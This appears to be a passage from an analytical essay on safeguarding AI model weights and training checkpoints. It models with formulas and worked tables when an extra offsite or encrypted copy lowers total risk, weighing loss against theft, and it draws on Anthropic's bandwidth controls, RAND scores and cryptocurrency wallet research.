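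Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. The company said the controls had already helped, because setting them up forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

Anthropic's descriptions of these controls don't include the traffic limit or a rule for backups. In 2025 the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. A backup link exempt from the cap would be another exception, and staff would have to keep reviewing it as long as it existed.

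Since 2025 Anthropic has also required a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. The employee has to use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. A site could use the same procedure to authorise each offsite copy.

In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the bandwidth controls made removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, which is a weaker claim than saying they made removal impractical. Other controls prevented anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, so an offsite vault in the cloud would have to be inside that perimeter or be exempt. Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop state attackers or insiders with access to systems that process the weights.

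Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate, on a very small scale, how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

Anthropic was more optimistic by 19 October, when its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the company had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. The company had given less attention to the corresponding physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", and it added new goals for the physical security of its data centres.

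A strict cap is easier to keep at an isolated site that runs a finished model than at one that trains a model. The weights go in once, and only the model's answers have to come out. A training run keeps producing new checkpoints, and each copy sent offsite is subject to the cap.

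## When does one more copy reduce the total risk?

To weigh theft against loss, a developer can convert both into expected costs, meaning the probability of each event multiplied by the damage it does. Let $q$ be the chance that some event destroys a given copy within a year, and $p$ the chance that a thief gets a usable version of it. Suppose there are $n$ equally exposed copies, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance of losing all of them is $q^n$, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. If losing the run costs $L$ and theft costs $T$, the expected cost per year is

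$$C(n) = L\,q^n + T\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

The first term shrinks very quickly as $n$ grows, while the second grows almost in proportion to $n$.

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates: $L$ is $1 billion, $T$ is $10 billion, $q$ is 1 per cent and $p$ is 2 per cent. The vaults in the table have the same $q$, but their $p$ is 0.05 per cent.

| Copies | Expected cost of losing the run | Expected cost of theft | Total |
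|---|---|---|---|
| Training site only | $10 million | $200 million | $210 million |
| Training site and an equally exposed copy | $0.1 million | $396 million | $396.1 million |
| Training site and one vault | $0.1 million | $204.9 million | $205 million |
| Training site and two vaults | about $1,000 | $209.8 million | $209.8 million |

A second copy as exposed to theft as the first reduces the expected cost of losing the checkpoint by $9.9 million but adds $196 million of expected theft, so it raises the total risk. The vault copy saves the same amount and adds only $4.9 million, so it lowers the total. A second vault copy also adds $4.9 million but saves only about $0.1 million, because little risk of loss remains.

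Encryption is one way to get $p$ as low as 0.05 per cent. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of taking the vault's tapes and a 1 in 40 chance of also getting the key, the chance of getting both is 0.05 per cent.

In every row, most of the cost comes from possible theft at the training site. Reducing the chance of theft there from 2 to 1.9 per cent would save $10 million a year, as much as adding a second copy that nobody could destroy or steal.

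### The break-even point

Real copies are rarely equally exposed. Let $Q$ be the current chance of losing every copy and $P$ the current chance that a thief gets at least one. Adding an independent copy with its own chances $q'$ and $p'$ saves $LQ(1-q')$ and adds $T(1-P)p'$. The two are equal when

$$p' = \frac{L}{T}\cdot\frac{Q(1-q')}{1-P}$$

With the same inputs, a second copy reduces the total risk only if its yearly chance of theft is below about 0.1 per cent.

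In a war, the first site's yearly chance of destruction might rise to 20 per cent. A second copy outside the war zone would then save $198 million, and the break-even theft risk would rise to about 2 per cent, so even a copy as exposed to theft as the training site would just be worth having. A third copy that exposed would not be worth having, because the second would have cut the chance of losing every copy to 0.2 per cent. The break-even theft risk for a third copy is about 0.02 per cent.

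A vault's reliability matters much less than its secrecy. If the vault copy had a 30 per cent chance of failing instead of 1 per cent, it would still save $7 million, down from $9.9 million. Raising its chance of theft from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent would cost the same $2.9 million.

### When one event destroys several copies

Suppose each of two sites still has a 1 per cent chance of losing its data, but a fifth of that chance comes from events that destroy both copies, such as an intruder using a shared administrator account. The chance of losing both is then about 0.21 per cent, 20 times the 0.01 per cent that the simple formula gives. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, a paper on keeping digital records long term, warns that even small correlations can make such estimates "wildly optimistic". It says some correlations arise because operators dealing with one disaster are more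 likely to make mistakes that cause another.

The second copy still saves $7.9 million in this example, so it is worth having if it is in a good vault. Shared events matter more when choosing a third copy, which would save only about $64,000 if it were exposed to the same ones, but $2 million if it were not.

In a military campaign, an attacker who destroys the first copy has some chance $r$ of destroying the second too, so the second copy saves $Lq(1-r)$. With a 20 per cent chance of losing the first site and $r$ at 50 per cent, as it might be for two sites in the same region, the second copy saves $100 million instead of $198 million. Its break-even falls from 2 to 1 per cent.

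Estimating $r$ is difficult because events that destroy several sites are rare. In *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006) used records of real failures to test designs meant to cope with correlated failures, but such records are a better guide to ordinary outages than to wars.

### When thefts are connected

Connected thefts have the opposite effect on the formula. If two copies each have a 2 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 4 per cent minus the chance that both are. That comes to 2 per cent if the same intruder would always take both, and 4 per cent if thieves never took both in one year. The second copy therefore adds between zero and $200 million of theft risk, and the $196 million in the table is close to the maximum.

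Sharing administrators, software or keys between the sites is still not a good idea, because the same person could delete both copies and linking the sites can raise the chance of theft at each. If the vault's staff or software gave intruders a new way into the training site and raised its chance of theft from 2 to 2.1 per cent, the extra $9.995 million in expected loss would cancel the vault's whole benefit.

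Storing a copy with a different operator with different staff in another country protects against disasters that would destroy the other copies, but it also gives a thief more people to bribe. Encryption reduces the theft risk, because the new operator can hold the copy without being able to read it.

### Nobody has measured these probabilities

The closest thing to public estimates of $p$ is RAND's scores for its 38 attack vectors. Each score is a rough rating, from 1 to 5, of how likely it is that a single operation by a certain class of attacker could carry out one step of a theft. The assumed victim is an average technology company with basic security. To get a yearly probability for a particular vault, a developer would also need to know how many attackers will try, how the steps combine and how much the vault's defences help.

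The experts who produced the scores disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Counting known thefts would not resolve that disagreement, because many state operations never become public. The chance of destruction is easier to estimate, at least for fires and floods, because these are hard to hide when they destroy a data centre.

A developer that is unsure about $p'$ should use its average over the plausible values, and high values dominate that average. Suppose the vault's true chance of theft is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. The average is about 0.5 per cent, so the vault adds $49 million of expected theft losses to save $9.9 million. Using the geometric midpoint of 0.1 per cent instead would wrongly suggest that the vault roughly breaks even. Without better information, the developer should not build the vault. If an independent inspection ruled out the higher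 figure, the vault would save about $8.9 million a year after counting the remaining theft risk. With an even chance of that result, the inspection is worth up to about $4.5 million for each year the vault would operate.

### How the answer changes during a run

$L$ and $T$ both grow as training proceeds, but not necessarily at the same rate. On day 10 of a 100-day run costing $1 billion, losing the run would waste $100 million of computing. A thief with that checkpoint might save about the same amount and gain little else. If $L$ and $T$ are equal, the break-even for a second copy is about 1 per cent, so even a mediocre vault would do, though it would protect very little. By the end of the run, when theft might cost ten times as much as loss, the break-even returns to 0.1 per cent.

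Once the developer has installed the finished model at several sites, $L$ falls sharply, but a thief can still steal the vault copy. If the values stay constant over a 100-day run, the vault's net saving of $5 million a year comes to about $1.4 million. Leaving the copy in the vault afterwards adds about $13,400 a day in expected theft costs, which cancels that saving after roughly 100 days. The locks described earlier last up to 150 days and can extend past that point, so the developer needs a way to retire copies early by destroying their keys.

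### Splitting a checkpoint instead of copying it

A threshold scheme changes both formulas. If any $k$ of $n$ parts can rebuild the checkpoint, a thief needs at least $k$ parts, and the developer loses the data only when at least $n-k+1$ parts are gone:

$$P_{\text{theft}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}, \qquad P_{\text{loss}} = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i}$$

Here $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ parts out of $n$. With $k=1$, these are the formulas for ordinary copies.

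Suppose the developer keeps the checkpoint at the training site and also splits it among five vaults, any three of which can rebuild it. Each vault is as poorly protected as the second site in the table, with $p$ at 2 per cent and $q$ at 1 per cent. The chance that thieves rob at least three vaults is

$$10(0.02)^3(0.98)^2 + 5(0.02)^4(0.98) + (0.02)^5 \approx 0.0078\%$$

Repeating the calculation with 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent gives about a 0.001 per cent chance of losing three or more parts. The scheme therefore saves almost the full $10 million, while adding $0.76 million in expected theft losses. Keeping one whole copy in a vault with $p$ at 0.05 per cent adds $4.9 million, so splitting a copy across five mediocre vaults can be safer than keeping it whole in a good one.

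That result depends heavily on the thefts being independent. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year that one intruder can read all five vaults, for example through a shared cloud account, the added cost of theft rises to about $10.6 million and exceeds the saving. Correlation between thefts lowers the combined theft risk for ordinary copies, but under a threshold scheme, correlated thefts can account for nearly all of that risk.

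### Published models of the trade-off

No published risk model seems to cover AI checkpoints specifically. The closest ones come from research on protecting cryptocurrency, whose owners can lose their money by losing a secret key or letting a thief get it.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the best share $\tau$ of an owner's signatures to require before anyone can spend the money. If $u$ is the chance that the owner can produce enough signatures, $a$ the chance that an attacker can, and $V$ the value of the money, the expected loss is

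$$\frac{V}{2}\,u\,a + V(1-u)$$

If both can spend the money, the model assumes each is equally likely to do so first. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers both $u$ and $a$. In the paper's illustrated case, $u = 1-\tau^2/2$ and $a = 1-1.25\tau^2$, and the best $\tau$ is about 0.77, between 3 of 4 signatures and 4 of 5. Better security or easier access for the owner raises the best threshold. A locked safe justifies requiring more signatures because each extra signature then hinders the thief more than the owner.

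Two changes adapt this model to checkpoints. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need to reach them before the owner does, so theft does its full damage whenever the attacker succeeds. Theft may also do ten times as much damage as loss. With both changes, the best threshold on the same curves rises to about 0.89, the point at which the attacker's chance of success reaches zero.

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) distinguishes three faults: a key may be lost, leaked (both the owner and an attacker have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). In its model, a wallet fails if the owner cannot open it or an attacker can. The chance of failure generally falls exponentially as the number of keys grows, if the owner combines them well.

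Two keys are sometimes no safer than one. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of loss and a 1 per cent chance of leaking, a single key fails 2 per cent of the time. The failure rate is still 2 per cent if both keys are required, because losing either locks the owner out, or if either key is accepted, because a leak of either lets an attacker in. If keys can also be stolen, Eyal finds that the owner may be better off ignoring the second one. With three keys, requiring any two cuts the failure rate to about 0.06 per cent, and he finds this common arrangement best in many settings.

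*Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) finds that when the owner adds keys that are easy to lose but cannot leak, the best design accepts any one of them or a majority of the ordinary keys. This fits the break-even calculation, in which an unreliable vault is still useful if thieves cannot read its contents. Adding two keys that leak easily but are never lost cut the failure rate by about a factor of ten. The owner can require such a key in addition to others, much as a developer can require a key share as well as the encrypted checkpoint.

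These studies of wallets treat every failure as equally bad. Research on data storage more often treats preventing theft and preventing loss as separate goals. In *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012) divide the data into blocks and keep several copies of each. A thief needs a copy of every block, so using more blocks makes theft harder, while keeping more copies of each block makes the data harder to destroy. Their method finds the arrangements in which no goal can be improved without making another worse, and the user then chooses among them.

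A checkpoint can be split into two blocks, with two copies of each block stored across four separate sites. With the same risks at each site, 1 per cent for loss and 2 per cent for theft, the chance that the whole checkpoint is stolen is 0.16 per cent and the chance that it is lost is 0.02 per cent. The 3-of-5 threshold scheme uses one more site but less total storage, and both risks are at least 20 times smaller because any three parts are enough to rebuild the checkpoint.

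In *Co-residence based data vulnerability vs. security in cloud computing system*, Levitin, Xing and Dai (2018) consider splitting data into blocks and copying the blocks in a cloud where an attacker's virtual machine may land on the same server as the victim's. They look for the best arrangement under limits on theft, corruption and cost. A developer could similarly set a maximum acceptable chance of theft and then minimise the chance of losing the run, which would avoid having to put a price on theft.

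*Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system* (Xing and Levitin, 2017) assumes that attacks on different servers succeed independently. That is reasonable if the servers have different defences, but much less so if one software flaw exposes them all. Eyal also assumes independence, as do Ray and Saraswathi, and Eyal lists dependence between faults as an open problem. In all these models, dividing access can reduce both risks together, but their very low failure rates would not apply to vaults that share accounts or software.

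### Fewer copies or more?

Security advice for developers is generally to keep few copies. The main example for AI is RAND's recommendation to centralise the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Continuity advice is to keep several copies, and its best-known form is the 3-2-1 rule, under which people keep three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage media, with one copy offsite. The American photographer Peter Krogh popularised the rule in the 2000s through *The DAM Book*, his guide to managing digital photographs. A 2012 paper for US-CERT, then the US government's computer-emergency team, recommended it to the general public.

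A photographer who loses the only copy of a picture can't take it again, but a stolen duplicate usually does little harm. $T$ in the model is therefore close to zero, and nearly every extra copy reduces the total risk. The same is true of libraries. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* describes two preservation systems, one in Florida and one that the British Library was developing, that used three or four copies at separate sites. LOCKSS, in which libraries preserve the same material together, had between 6 and 80 or more copies of each item.

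Even if theft did no harm, extra copies would soon add little benefit. *Management of Data Replication for PC Cluster-based Cloud Storage System* (2011) calculates the smallest number of copies that meets an availability target, because more would only waste storage and bandwidth. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being unavailable, two copies meet a target of 99.99 per cent and three meet 99.9999 per cent.

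The two kinds of advice conflict less than they appear to. The 3-2-1 rule counts the original as one of the three copies and requires only one to be offsite. A developer can satisfy it with the checkpoint in the cluster's shared storage, a tape in a locked room at the same site and a second tape in an offsite vault. This adds only one site, which could still be among RAND's limited number of approved locations. The tape at the training site needs the same encryption and custody as the one in the vault.

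### Whose losses count?

The largest disagreement is over $T$. A developer that counts only its own losses would include lost sales and the lead it loses to competitors. The public could suffer much more if criminals used the stolen model for cyberattacks or a hostile government used it to build weapons. Keeping $L$ at $1 billion, the choice of $T$ decides whether the vault in the earlier table is worth having:

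| Cost of theft | Break-even chance of theft for a second copy | Net effect of a vault with $p$ at 0.05 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 per cent | Saves $9.4 million a year |
| $10 billion | 0.1 per cent | Saves $5 million a year |
| $100 billion | 0.01 per cent | Costs $39 million a year |

The vault stops being worthwhile when a theft would cost more than about $20 billion. It could therefore make sense for a developer but be a mistake for society, if a theft would cost the developer less than that and society more.

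The argument for counting public harm is the one usually made about pollution, that a company that doesn't pay for the damage it causes will do too little to prevent it. RAND accepts that companies may reach very different views of adequate security when they mainly risk their own money, but considers this a problem when a breach could harm many others. Thiergart and colleagues expect models that can automate AI research to have "significant implications for geopolitics". If they are right, much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company that developed the model.

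However, the public harm from theft is very hard to price, and a large enough figure would rule out every data centre that serves the model, as well as backups. The public may also be harmed when a run is destroyed. If a hostile state sabotages a project to overtake it, the developer's own country could suffer as well as the company. Multiplying both $L$ and $T$ by ten does not change the break-even point, but adding public harm only to the theft side biases the result against copies.

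Ray and Saraswathi also count only the owner's private loss. They note that the social loss from stolen bitcoin would be smaller than the private loss if the attacker's welfare counted to some degree, because the thief gains what the owner loses. Stolen weights may differ, because the developer still has the model and a thief could use the copy to harm people who had no part in the decision to make it. A thief might also use it productively, which supporters of openly published models would count as a benefit. But a developer can't choose who steals its weights, so relying on that benefit to justify a weakly protected vault would be imprudent.

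A regulator could avoid putting a price on public harm by limiting the chance of theft directly. The limit would have to cover all of a developer's copies together. If ten copies each have an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 0.5 per cent.
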